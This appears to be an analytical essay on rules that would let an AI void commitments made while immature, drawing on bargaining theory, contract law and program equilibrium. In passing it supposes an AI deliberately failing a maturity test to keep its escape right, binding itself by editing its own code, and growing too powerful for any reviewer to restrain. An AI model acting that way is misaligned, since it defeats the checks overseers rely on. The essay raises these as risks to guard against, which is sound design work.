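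A publicly known voidability rule weakens an AI's bargaining position only against opponents who can't back down as easily. If A and B each face a penalty of 1 for backing down, each gets half. If the rule removes A's penalty while B's stays at 1, A gets a third, and if B's is 3, A gets a fifth. If neither faces a penalty, each gets half.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, finds the same tendency when bargainers who have made their first demands can only stick to them or accept the other side's offer. The costs then determine only a range of possible outcomes. If both costs are 1, A gets between a third and two thirds. If A's cost falls to 0.2, A gets between 9% and 55%.

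A voidability rule wouldn't always let an AI back down without penalty, because the rule's trigger has to apply. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies commitments that will probably fail to bind, including contracts that a party can probably find a valid reason to escape. If both sides are unlikely to be bound, haggle equally well and care only about their average payoffs, they divide the gains roughly in proportion to their chances of being bound. An AI with a 2% chance of being bound would get about a quarter of the gains against an opponent with a 6% chance. The opponent can open with a tougher demand because the AI knows that insisting on its own terms is more likely to end in no deal.

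Even weak commitments can be worth making, because they affect where the two sides compromise. Tatur's example is Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had expected Greece to give way. An AI with a voidability rule might likewise keep announcing tough positions that nobody fully believes.

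People often bargain less ruthlessly than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division, and if the pair didn't agree, the proposer got €2 and the other person got nothing. When only the other person could commit in advance to a minimum share, theory predicted a demand for €10, but people typically committed to about half. In later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. These commitments were irrevocable, but Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people chose how much backing down would cost them. Opponents conceded more to credible commitments, yet people commonly chose a cost too low to make theirs fully credible. AIs might not share the sense of fairness that seems to have restrained the people in these experiments.

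### Does the rule prevent crashes?

Suppose two AIs have both committed to dare in a game of Chicken. If neither can void its commitment, they are certain to crash. If each voids its commitment independently with probability 0.3, the probability of a crash is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they are copies of one model and always void on the same occasions, the probability of a crash is 0.7.

This assumes that both AIs would have committed anyway, but they may commit more often if the rule makes committing less dangerous. Suppose that without the rule each commits half the time, and uncommitted AIs swerve when they meet a committed one. The crash risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rule leads each to commit 70% of the time, and each voids 30% of its commitments, each ends up bound 49% of the time. The crash risk is then 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, which is barely lower than without the rule. If each commits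 more than about 71% of the time, the rule makes crashes more common.

Game theory predicts an offset of about this size if each AI was originally indifferent between committing and staying free. The chance of meeting a bound opponent deters each AI from committing. When voiding makes bound opponents rarer, committing becomes more attractive, and AIs do it more often until bound opponents are as common as before. The crash risk therefore stays at 25% until *v* reaches 0.5, the point at which both AIs always commit. Above that, the risk falls, reaching 16% when *v* is 0.6.

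The rule works better if AIs would always commit even without it, as the argument about commitment races suggests they might. In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, trying to commit has a small cost and may fail. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen 2022) explains why both sides then try to commit to taking everything. A flexible bargainer would get a fair share anyway, so committing to one isn't worth even a small cost. Trying to commit to taking everything brings a gain whenever the attempt succeeds and the other side's fails.

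Suppose each attempt to commit in this model succeeds 90% of the time, and the two sides split 100 units evenly if both fail. They deadlock 81% of the time, and each gets about 9.5 units on average. If a voidability rule releases each side from 30% of its successful commitments, the deadlock rate falls to about 40% and each side's average rises to about 30 units. Both sides were already making the most aggressive commitment they could, so the rule can't lead them to commit more aggressively.

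*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gives a reason to worry that uncertain commitments can prevent agreement. In its model, the two sides make their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Dutta works through a simple version in which the loss is either zero or more than the whole amount being divided. If the probability of the larger loss is below one half, every equilibrium involves some disagreement. Miettinen explains that when commitments are likely enough to hold, there are also equilibria in which the sides make compatible demands and settle.

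A greedy demand succeeds when the other side can back down, so a rule that makes backing down easier for both sides can encourage greedy demands. Suppose each side independently has an 80% chance of being unable to back down if there is no rule, and a 40% chance if there is one. If both sides make greedy demands, the chance that neither can back down falls from 64% to 16% under the rule. But without the rule, they might have made compatible demands and avoided conflict.

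The problem may be worse with more parties. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, bargaining that requires unanimous agreement can be efficient only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient. A group of AIs with voidability rules might therefore do better to divide a resource by majority vote than to give each member a veto.

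Letting each side see what the other has done also helps. Miettinen describes two later papers in which the second side sees the first side's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The first side then leaves the second enough that a counter-commitment isn't worth the risk. In the example with 100 units, it has to leave about 6 if commitments hold 90% of the time, about 21 if they hold 70% of the time, and half if they hold 50% of the time. An easier exit therefore makes the division fairer when the sides move in turn. But the second side must see exactly what the first is demanding, because even a little noise can bring the conflict back.

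Commitments that wear off are also less destructive if the sides can keep talking. In a 2014 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, incompatible commitments delay agreement instead of destroying the whole surplus, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the commitments expire. A voidability rule would have a similar effect on two AIs that were refusing to trade, since they could resume talks after one of them matured, but it would come too late for AIs that had already gone to war.

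### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol is meant to detect clashes between commitments before any of them binds. It requires a shared system for making commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, that can record when each agent published its commitment. The name refers to a driver in the game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and has one last chance to catch it when it comes back.

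Every commitment begins with a tentative period of fixed length, during which the agent can withdraw it. Nobody can shorten the period, because if they could, agents would race to be the first to end theirs.

Before the period ends, each agent submits a hidden final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The system stores a hash, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the decision but lets others check it later. The agent adds random data before the decision is hashed, so that nobody can identify it by hashing every likely answer. When the period ends, the agent reveals its decision, and the system rejects the commitment if the decision doesn't match the hash. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent that tells its opponent "I'm definitely going to dare" lets the opponent stop it.

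An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own tentative period ends later. Suppose that one second into a game of Chicken, Alice commits to dare, and a second later Bob does the same, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob's tentative period ends later, so he can submit "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine", and Alice can't do the same. She keeps her commitment, so his lapses and he swerves. Bob could still dare, but both know that Alice committed first, and he has a safe option that she lacks.

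This avoids the crash but may leave them with a poor deal. In the protocol's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If Alice dares and Bob swerves, she gains 10 and he loses 20. Both would prefer to stop and have Bob publicly admit that Alice is tougher and pay her 1, since she would then gain 11 and he would lose only 1. But if Alice withdrew her commitment first, Bob could still dare. A fourth rule solves this by letting Bob make a new commitment to the deal and letting Alice's withdrawal depend on it. Alice can refuse and hold out for better terms, so the protocol may also need a deadline for offers.

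Boomerang is stricter than a voidability rule because every commitment is tentative at first, and more permissive because an agent can withdraw during that period for any reason. It would help the two AIs that defined bullying differently if both had to register their vows and their tentative periods overlapped. If one vow had become binding years before the other AI existed, only the newer AI could withdraw. A voidability rule could still release the older AI if its window for voiding was open. With both safeguards, AIs could use the tentative period to resolve clashes that are visible early and the right to void to resolve some of the rest.

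The protocol depends heavily on agents using its shared system. They must find that committing there uses fewer resources, is more convenient or is more credible than committing elsewhere, or they will make the forbidden commitments outside the system. The protocol's designer considers this the hardest part. Once most agents used the system, they could penalise those who went around it, but each would prefer to leave the penalising to others. An AI that binds itself by editing its own code may not need the system at all.

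Agents could also cheat by using proxies. Alice could announce that she will keep her commitment and then pay a trusted agent to add the random data and submit the hash for her. Her opponent doesn't know the random data and so can't prove to the system that it knows her decision. The proxy could cancel her commitment, but if it has a reputation for following instructions, her announcement is credible before the period ends, which the hidden decisions were supposed to prevent. The protocol has no settled solution to this problem.

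### Voiding threats but keeping promises

A rule could let the AI void its threats but not its promises. Suppliers and lenders could then rely on the AI's promises and would charge no premium. But the AI would still be bound by foolish promises, such as an agreement to run a service that it later finds harmful.

Many commitments contain both a threat and a promise. A kidnapper who demands a ransom threatens to harm the hostage and promises to release the hostage after payment. These are easy to separate, since the rule can let an AI in the kidnapper's position void the threat and still hold it to the promise. An AI's promise to defend an ally is harder to separate, because it is also a threat to anyone who might attack the ally. If the AI can void the threat, the ally loses the protection it was promised.

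In other cases, whether something is a threat depends on what the target was entitled to. Suppose an AI gives a factory free forecasts and says it will stop unless the factory pays. This looks like a threat if the factory had a right to the forecasts, and like an ordinary offer to sell them if it didn't.

The AI shouldn't be the only one to classify its commitments, because it could call any promise it regretted a threat. People usually want the promises they receive to bind, but not the threats, so the other party could decide instead, and a commitment would stay in force only as long as that party wanted it to. Simple cases would need no judge, but an ally and a potential attacker would disagree about whether a pledge to defend the ally should bind. A thief could also release an AI from its vow to resist theft.

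An AI needs some defensive commitments. If opponents know that it will abandon any threat when they introduce a new consideration, they can exploit it as they exploited open-minded Alice. But an outside classifier would find it hard to separate defence from aggression. Both AIs in Kokotajlo's story thought they were defending themselves against bullies. A classifier who adopted one AI's definition would have sided with that AI.

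A cruder distinction might work better. The rule could hold an AI to its refusals, such as turning down an unfair offer, but let it void any vow to leave the other side worse off than if they had never dealt with each other. An outside reviewer could usually tell which kind of commitment the AI had made without deciding which division was fair. The AI could still refuse a demand for $6 out of $10 some of the time, as in the earlier example, but it could also void both vows to punish bullying. It would lose some of its power to deter theft and sabotage, which refusing to trade does not prevent. It would have to rely on its developer or the courts for protection, as most people rely on the police.

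## Who decides that the AI was too immature to commit

Joseph Dodson's date of birth settled whether he was a minor when he bought his truck, and courts with no stake in the truck decided how much he could recover. Nobody has set an age of majority for AIs, so someone has to judge whether the AI was competent. Unless the rule names somebody else, the AI will judge itself. It would find that it had been immature, cancel the commitment and work out what it owed without hearing the counterparty's side.

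A seller can sue a minor who cancels a purchase and keeps the goods. But if an AI beyond the reach of any court does the same with computing power, the supplier can only complain, so the rule's requirement of restitution will not lower the supplier's price.

Judges made Tennessee's rule on minors' contracts, and it applied to Dodson and the Shraders as it did to any other minor and seller. An AI writes its own rule and can tailor it to the commitments it is likely to regret. Counterparties can respond to a self-serving rule by charging more or refusing to deal, which gives the AI some reason for moderation. But the target of a threat never chose to deal with the AI, so they can't respond in these ways.

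The law on minors also treats the protected party as the weaker one. An AI may be weak when it makes a commitment but much stronger than its counterparty by the time it voids it. A small firm that supplied the AI early on could then have to argue against an AI that understands the contract, the evidence and the firm's finances better than the firm does.

Contract law is least useful for the commitments that cause the most worry. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a lecture on how people try to control their own later behaviour, Schelling (1982) explains that a promise needs a recipient. The recipient can release the person who made the promise, so courts can't enforce a promise to oneself. Schelling calls such a promise a vow, a term from the legal scholar Charles Fried. An AI that edits its own code to punish bullies has made a vow. No court would enforce it, so courts have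 no procedure for releasing the AI from it either.

### Promises that can be dropped at will

If an AI decides for itself when it may void a promise, the promise may not bind it at all. Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it can perform or withdraw at will. When two parties exchange promises and one promise is illusory, neither party is bound, so the AI couldn't hold the counterparty to its promise either.

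Peter Mattei, a property developer, was planning a shopping centre next to land owned by Amelia Hopper. After months of negotiation, he accepted her offer to sell the land for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase. The purchase was subject to an agent obtaining leases for the centre that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". Before the 120 days were up, Hopper's lawyer told Mattei she wouldn't sell. The trial court sided with her, reasoning that Mattei's promise was illusory because the contract let him decide whether the leases satisfied him.

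California's highest court reversed that decision. As Spence explained in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), courts treat satisfaction clauses in two ways. If the clause concerns something like mechanical fitness or commercial quality, the buyer can reject only what a reasonable person would reject. If it concerns taste or judgment, the buyer's own judgment decides, as long as it is honest. The value of a lease depends on its length, the rent, the tenant's finances and line of business, and much else, so the court applied the honesty test. Mattei's duty to judge the leases in good faith was enough to make his promise a real one, since he couldn't reject them merely because he no longer wanted the deal.

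A voidability rule could impose a similar duty. To void a commitment, the AI would have to sincerely believe that it had judged the commitment badly, and dissatisfaction with the commitment itself wouldn't count. This restates the difference between competence-based and outcome-based exceptions as a duty of honesty.

But a duty of good faith protects the other side better when somebody can test it. The Supreme Court of California later repeated that every contract contains an implied promise not to injure the other side's right to its benefits. If Mattei had turned away excellent tenants just after land prices fell, Hopper could have asked a judge to infer that he was looking for a way out of the deal. Nobody can cross-examine an AI that assesses its own sincerity in private, and even a sincere AI may be good at finding faults in promises it would like to escape.

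Some parts of the trigger don't depend on sincerity. An outsider could search the AI's records to see whether it had considered a rival standard of fairness before it vowed to punish bullies. Whether a clear-headed agent would have refused to make the vow is more a matter of judgment, like whether a lease is satisfactory. The rule could therefore require proof on the first question and leave only the second to judgment.

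### France's exception and Norway's use of it

Governments have also tried to keep this kind of decision for themselves. From 1885, Norway and two of its state banks sold bonds in France and elsewhere. France maintained that the bonds promised payment in gold. A Norwegian law of 1923 let debtors postpone such payments if the creditor refused banknotes. After thirty years of diplomatic correspondence, France took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

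In *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), France and Norway had both accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance. France had made an exception for matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Because the acceptances were reciprocal, Norway could use France's exception too, and it announced that it understood the dispute to be a domestic matter. The Court decided by twelve votes to three that it couldn't hear the case. It didn't consider whether the exception was valid, because neither country had questioned it.

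One of the twelve, Lauterpacht (1957), thought they should have, and argued in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* that France's whole acceptance was invalid. Under its statute, the Court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, and France had tried to take over that job. More fundamentally, France had accepted an obligation only as far as it believed itself bound, which to Lauterpacht meant that it had accepted none. He regarded the document as a statement of political purpose without legal force.

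He did not object to narrow obligations. A government could exclude almost everything from the Court's jurisdiction, as long as the Court decided whether a particular case fell within what remained. On this view, an AI could give itself a broad right to void its commitments and still have promised something, if somebody else decided when the right applied. If the AI made that decision itself, careful wording wouldn't help, because the AI would also interpret the wording.

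This may be too strict an account of how self-judged exceptions work in practice. The majority gave effect to the French exception. The United States had a similar exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America" and, as Lauterpacht noted in *Interhandel* (1959), invoked it in a dispute with Switzerland. Countries evidently saw some point in making commitments with such exceptions.

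Embarrassment may explain why governments don't use these exceptions to escape every obligation, but an AI might not feel it. Norway invoked the French exception as a last resort and then barely mentioned it again. Lauterpacht attributed this to a government's reluctance to rely on an objection that rested only on its own word. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* expresses serious doubt that the Court should have read Norway's position that way.

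France had reserved the right to keep a dispute out of the International Court of Justice by declaring it a domestic matter. When France sued Norway on behalf of French bondholders, Norway invoked the same reservation, and the court declined to hear the case. An AI's counterparties could also insist on equal terms. If the AI can void a commitment whenever it concludes that it judged badly, a firm that has promised it ten years of computing power will want the same right. Before settling on a broad exception, an AI should consider how it would fare if its suppliers had one too.

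### Why the later AI should get its way

A reviewer who establishes that the AI now rejects an old promise has shown that the earlier and later AI disagree, but not that the later AI's view should prevail.

In many everyday cases we side with the earlier self. A man who expects to get drunk asks a friend to keep his car keys, and we think the friend should refuse when he later demands them back. Schelling begins his lecture with a harder case from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down so that the ship's blacksmith can sear the stump with a hot iron. Ahab understands what they are about to do and why, and begs them not to do it. Hardly anyone thinks the sailors should have let him go.

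If we can override what a person wants now, the later AI's judgment can't take priority simply because it came later. A better reason to favor it is that the earlier AI lacked something. Schelling describes a man who won't get up in the morning as his usual self with something missing, since he can't yet picture what being late for work will be like. An AI that has never thought of a rival standard of fairness is incomplete in much the same way.

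Schelling then questions his own example. He writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has nobody to speak for it. He also doubts that gratitude proves much. If you hurt Ahab to save my life, my thanks don't show that you did right, and he suspects the same may be true when the person you hurt is my own earlier self. A mature AI will no doubt be glad to escape an old promise, but the earlier AI that made it will no longer be there to object.

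Courts have occasionally sided with the later self without explaining why. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case about a divorced couple's frozen embryos. Before each round of fertility treatment, the couple had filled out a form to specify what should happen to any spare embryos. The wife wrote that if they separated, the embryos should go to her for implantation, and the husband signed. They had twins and later divorced, and he opposed her use of the four remaining embryos. The court found that the form wasn't a binding agreement between them. It added that even if it had been, the court wouldn't have made him a parent against his will.

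But the man's decisions to sign and later to object were both about whether he would become a parent, and Matsumura finds nothing in the court's reasoning to show why the second was more truly his. Matsumura also points out that if a changed person needn't keep an earlier person's promises, it becomes unclear why he should be punished for the earlier person's crimes.

An AI would do well not to argue that some other AI made its early promises, because people will then wonder who is responsible for the harm that other AI did and who owns the money it earned. The rule should treat the early and late AI as one agent that was once less competent. A thirty-year-old can void something he signed at sixteen without denying that he signed it.

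In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi is more sympathetic to people who change their minds. She thinks people who know little and are still thinking ought to keep revising their values, and that the power to bind themselves gets in the way. In her view, contract law should make some room for this, but people aren't entitled to impose losses on others for the sake of their own fickleness. She also observes that people can change their minds carelessly, just as they can make promises carelessly. An AI's later opinion therefore needs some support besides the fact that it came later.

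A person can limit a promise when making it, for example by promising only to try. But Bagchi notes that this helps only people who already have doubts. An overconfident AI wouldn't think to add an exception to a promise it felt sure about, so the rule has to cover its early commitments automatically.

The later AI might also be no wiser than the earlier one, because a developer can retrain it. Suppose an AI has promised a supplier ten years of cheap forecasts, and its developer wants to sell them at full price instead. The developer could train the AI on criticisms of such deals until it sincerely concluded that it had been too immature to make one. A rival of the supplier might persuade it of the same thing with enough well-chosen arguments. In either case, the AI would explain its change of mind the same way it would if it had really matured.

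A reviewer could guard against this by examining the AI's training records and disregarding any conclusion that appeared only after training on material about the commitment. The reviewer could also ask AIs from other developers the same question, and should be suspicious if only the AI that benefits from voiding the promise finds fault with it.

### Asking the earlier AI

A developer could save a copy of an AI on the day it makes an important commitment and consult that copy directly later. People can't consult their former selves this way. Schelling imagines two rival selves hiring attorneys to negotiate for them because they are never present at the same time.

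Years later, a reviewer could show the copy the possibility it had missed, without saying how things had turned out, and ask whether it would still have made the commitment. If it says no, it agrees with the later AI, and nobody has to choose between them. Open-minded Alice asks herself a similar question about her plans. The copy would be better placed to answer than she is, because no later experience has affected its memory of what it used to think.

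Asking a saved copy of the earlier AI whether its promise was a mistake should work best when the AI had overlooked something. If its reasoning was at fault, the copy will repeat the error and may insist that the promise was sound. A much more capable later AI might also be able to persuade the copy of anything, so the reviewer should present the question in neutral terms. Someone other than the AI or its developer has to store the copy, or the counterparty can't know that it is the original.

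### Forethought's safeguards for early deals

The published proposal closest to a voidability rule concerns deals between people, companies and countries. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers agreements made shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would advance extremely fast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought argues that putting off lasting decisions until we know more, as is usually advised, would rule out some good deals. Like insurance, those deals depend on neither side knowing what will happen.

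In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. Giving each side just enough to forgo the gamble leaves 98% of the resources to spare while the odds are even, but only 8.8% once one side has a 99% chance of winning.

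Most of this gain would be lost if both sides had to wait until they were wise, which is a reason to let them commit early and correct the mistakes afterwards. But a right to void could easily destroy the deal. If it became clear that the United States would have won, it would rather have 10,000 units than 5,000, and it could truthfully say that it hadn't known it would have won when it signed. That ignorance was the reason for the deal and doesn't show that the United States was incompetent. A reviewer who treated such ignorance as incompetence would also have to void every insurance policy on a house that didn't burn down.

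Forethought acknowledges that people will make bad deals too. It gives the example of the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing part of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little.

One of Forethought's safeguards is a test that people must pass before they can make an early deal. The test should measure judgment as well as knowledge, and Forethought admits that this is hard to define in a way most people would accept. Grace Ortelere, the teacher with the disputed pension, would have passed most tests of understanding. Passing a test could also mark the end of an AI's immaturity, but an AI that wanted to keep its right to void commitments might fail deliberately. A fixed final date would limit how long it could keep that right by failing.

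Another safeguard is an impartial procedure for voiding a deal if a party seriously misjudged it, given what anyone could have known at the time. A shorter version of the essay, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, calls such deals "clearly misconceived at the time". Courts already cancel contracts for duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but only in fairly extreme cases. Forethought suggests early deals might need broader grounds for cancellation.

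The two sides could also agree to let a future AI model decide whether their deal was poorly conceived. Forethought describes how an AI arbiter might settle bets about moral questions. The parties would choose a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model would have no personal ties to either party, and its biases might be easier to inspect than a person's. An AI with a voidability rule should pick a judge from a developer other than its own, since a successor from the same developer is likely to share its blind spots and might have an interest in the result.

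A voidability rule depends on three questions that Forethought leaves open: who should judge whether the AI was too immature to commit, what standard they should use, and how they should distinguish a real mistake from regret about the outcome.

### A judge who doesn't know the result

The judges who considered Grace Ortelere's pension knew how soon she had died after choosing it. Unlike human judges, an AI judge could perhaps forget such a fact.

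*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit themselves to forgetting. In one example, a spy wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB won't pay before checking the names, and has no reason to pay afterwards. If the buyer could inspect the list and then reliably forget it unless he paid, the sale could go ahead. Schlegel and Sun think AIs could do this by running inside secure hardware, which hides their data even from the machine's owner, proves to outsiders which program is running, and deletes what it is supposed to delete.

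Their method would suit reviews of old commitments, though they don't discuss such reviews. The AI and its counterparty would send their records from before the commitment to sealed hardware, along with a description of what the AI had overlooked. A model running on the hardware would decide whether a competent agent would have refused the commitment, report its answer, and delete everything else. The two sides could then reveal their records without worrying that the reviewer would use them for something else. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring the timing of operations and patterns of memory use.

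Keeping the judge from learning how a commitment turned out is harder than protecting the records. An AI usually asks to void a commitment because it has gone badly, so the request reveals the result. The rule could address this by making the AI submit all of its important early commitments for review, including the ones it wants to keep. The description of what the AI overlooked can also reveal the result. If the AI says it never considered whether its service might poison a river, the judge will guess that it did poison one.

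A judge also needs to be wise, which makes it harder to find one that doesn't know how the deal turned out. Forethought wants a future model because it will understand more than today's models do, but a model trained years later may have read about the outcome in the news. A model from the time of the deal won't know the outcome, but it may be as immature as the AI it is judging. The two could split the work. The later model would list the considerations that a competent agent should have weighed, mixing those that turned out to matter with others that didn't, and the earlier model would decide how much weight each should have had.

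If the AI has to report on all its early commitments, outsiders can also check for bias by counting. Suppose it made thousands of them, half turned out badly, and it claims to have been incompetent in 20 cases. If 18 of those 20 turned out badly, the AI seems to be looking for excuses. If its findings were unrelated to results, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 5,000 times. But foolish commitments tend to turn out worse than sensible ones. If 70% of foolish commitments turn out badly, an honest AI would produce such a split about 3.5% of the time, so the count is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove bias by itself.

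### Making each claim cost something

Reviews take effort, and an AI that gets them for free has little reason not to make dishonest claims. Suppose voiding a promise would gain the AI 100, and the reviewer judges both honest and dishonest claims correctly 90% of the time. A dishonest claim is then worth 10 on average, and an honest one 90. A fee of 12 per claim would stop dishonest claims, but it would also reduce the average value of an honest one to 78.

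A better rule would take a deposit of 12 and return it if the claim succeeds. A dishonest AI loses the deposit nine times in ten, which gives its claim a slightly negative expected value, while an honest AI loses it only once in ten and can still expect 88.8 from its claim. This avoids most of the harm that higher filing costs seem to have done in American bankruptcy.

The deposit has to be much larger if the reviewer is easy to fool. If half of all dishonest claims succeed, it must exceed 100, the full amount the AI stands to gain, and a young AI may not have that much. The calculation also depends on the AI knowing whether its claim is honest. An AI that has convinced itself it was too immature to commit will expect to get its deposit back.

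Reviewing a very small commitment might cost more than the commitment is worth. The AI could have a small yearly allowance for voiding such commitments without a review. Counterparties would know the most they could lose as a group and could account for it in their prices.

Schelling suggests that if people kept making shortsighted contracts, the law could require them to confirm every contract three times at fixed intervals. An AI could follow the same procedure before a commitment became binding. The delay would be a burden, but it would leave fewer mistakes to void later. It would catch commitments the AI made in haste, but not those that depended on something it had never thought of, since it could confirm them three times and still not think of it.

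### Who would enforce the decision

An AI currently can't generally own property or make contracts in its own name. When a company's AI agrees to something on its behalf, the law normally treats the company as the party to the contract. The company can't get out of the contract by arguing that its AI was too young. If it wants a right to void what the AI agrees to, it has to negotiate that right into each contract. *Mattei* suggests that a contract with such a clause can still be binding if the company has to use the clause in good faith. An independent reviewer would make the clause safer still.

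An AI that could make contracts for itself would need a way to guarantee that it would pay restitution. The obvious guarantee is its future earnings, but Forethought points out that courts in most common law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. They also restrict people's freedom to sign away income that is already guaranteed, to protect them from themselves. While it was still young, an AI could leave a deposit with a third party, but only from what it already had.

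A ruling by a court or reviewer won't restrain an AI that has become too powerful for them to control. Forethought warns that, in deals between countries, the prospect of a damaged reputation won't restrain a party that could take almost everything by breaking its word. Its proposed remedies include AI systems that would enforce a deal even against the country that built them. A young AI could likewise build obedience to the reviewer into its own code. But that would be an early commitment it couldn't void, and it would have chosen the reviewer before it was competent to choose one.

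Limiting the size of early commitments would reduce the harm a bad reviewer could do. Forethought suggests that society might forbid anyone to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. An AI that had only ever promised a tenth of what it might come to own could lose no more than that because of a bad reviewer. The counterparties would also have less to lose if the AI ignored the reviewer.

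## When the other party is also an AI

To judge whether an AI will keep its word, a human supplier has to rely on the AI's record, its deposit and whoever reviews its claims. Another AI might be able to read the code that will make the decision. It could then find the exact wording of the voidability rule in that code and respond to it before agreeing to anything.

### Programs that read each other

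The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who can't bind themselves both defect.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code and choose for them. Both players can submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, and each player gets 3 even though the game is played only once and no court enforces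 cooperation. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, describes the general result that programs in a two-player game can sustain any pair of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

An AI with a voidability rule would submit a program that cooperates unless the rule's trigger applies. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against it, even if the trigger were so narrow that it never applied in practice, because the extra clause makes the two programs' text differ. Two AIs that relied on exact copies would have to agree on the clause word for word.

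*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a less fragile program, which usually runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs of this kind, which treat opponents the same if they act the same. Against such a program, the wording of a voidability clause matters only insofar as it affects how often the clause leads to defection.

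### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a way out

Suppose A and B have both committed to cooperate, but A's program lets it void its commitment, which it does with probability *v*. B gets 3 if A keeps its commitment and nothing if A voids it and defects while B still cooperates, an average of 3(1 − *v*). Without a deal, both would defect and B would get 1, so B accepts the deal as long as *v* is at most 2/3.

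A gets 3 when it keeps its commitment and 5 when it voids it, an average of 3 + 2*v*, so A wants the loosest trigger B will tolerate. In a market, B could charge more to cover the risk, but the payoffs in this game are fixed, so B can only accept or refuse.

Now suppose each AI may void its commitment, with probability *v* and independently of the other. Each gets 3 if neither voids, 5 if it alone voids, nothing if only the other voids, and 1 if both do. Each AI's average payoff is 3(1 − *v*)² + 5*v*(1 − *v*) + *v*², which simplifies to 3 − *v* − *v*². If similar training makes both void on the same occasions, each gets either 3 or 1, for an average of 3 − 2*v*.

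| Chance of voiding | Only A may void: A's average | Only A may void: B's average | Both may void, independently: each | Both always void together: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.89 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.67 |

When the same condition lets either AI void its commitments, loosening that condition hurts both, so both have a reason to keep it strict. This is a strong argument for reciprocal rules, and France learned this when Norway used France's own exception against it.

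The argument fails if each AI writes its own trigger. If A voids with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, A's average is 3 + 2*a* − 3*b* − *ab*, which rises with *a* whatever *b* is. Each AI then does better with a loose trigger for itself and a tight one for the other, which is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that can read each other can avoid this by cooperating only with programs whose triggers are no looser than their own.

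Copies of one model do worse on average than unrelated AIs because either both void or both cooperate. A pair gets 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if only one voids, and 2 if both void. But neither copy is ever left with nothing while the other takes 5, so an AI that dislikes risk enough would prefer to be paired with a copy. An AI that values each payoff by its square root, for example, is better off with a copy at every *v* between 0 and 1.

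These figures include the losses from voiding but not the harm it prevents. Suppose that whenever the trigger applies, cooperating would do an AI some further harm *H*. Binding commitments then give each AI an average of 3 − *vH*. A reciprocal rule does better if *H* is more than 1 + *v* when the two AIs void independently, or more than 2 when they void together. Copies would tend to void together, so they should limit voiding to more serious mistakes.

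Restitution can replace reciprocity when only A may void. If A pays B 3 each time it voids, B gets 3 whether or not A voids, so it doesn't matter to B how easily the rule lets A void. Voiding leaves A with 2 instead of 3. Since B loses nothing, A's loss of 1 is also the pair's total loss, and A voids only if keeping the commitment would make it worse off by more than that.

### Paying to leave

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001), Sandholm and Lesser designed a contract for automated negotiators that sets a penalty for each side. Either side can leave at any time by paying its penalty, and no particular event has to happen first.

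Contracts with triggers have drawn three objections. An agent may not know every event that could matter, the list of events and their combinations can become too long to manage, and sometimes only one side can observe an event and could lie about it. The third objection applies to an AI's discovery that it was once immature, because only the AI can observe that. If the AI can pay to leave the contract, nobody has to verify the discovery.

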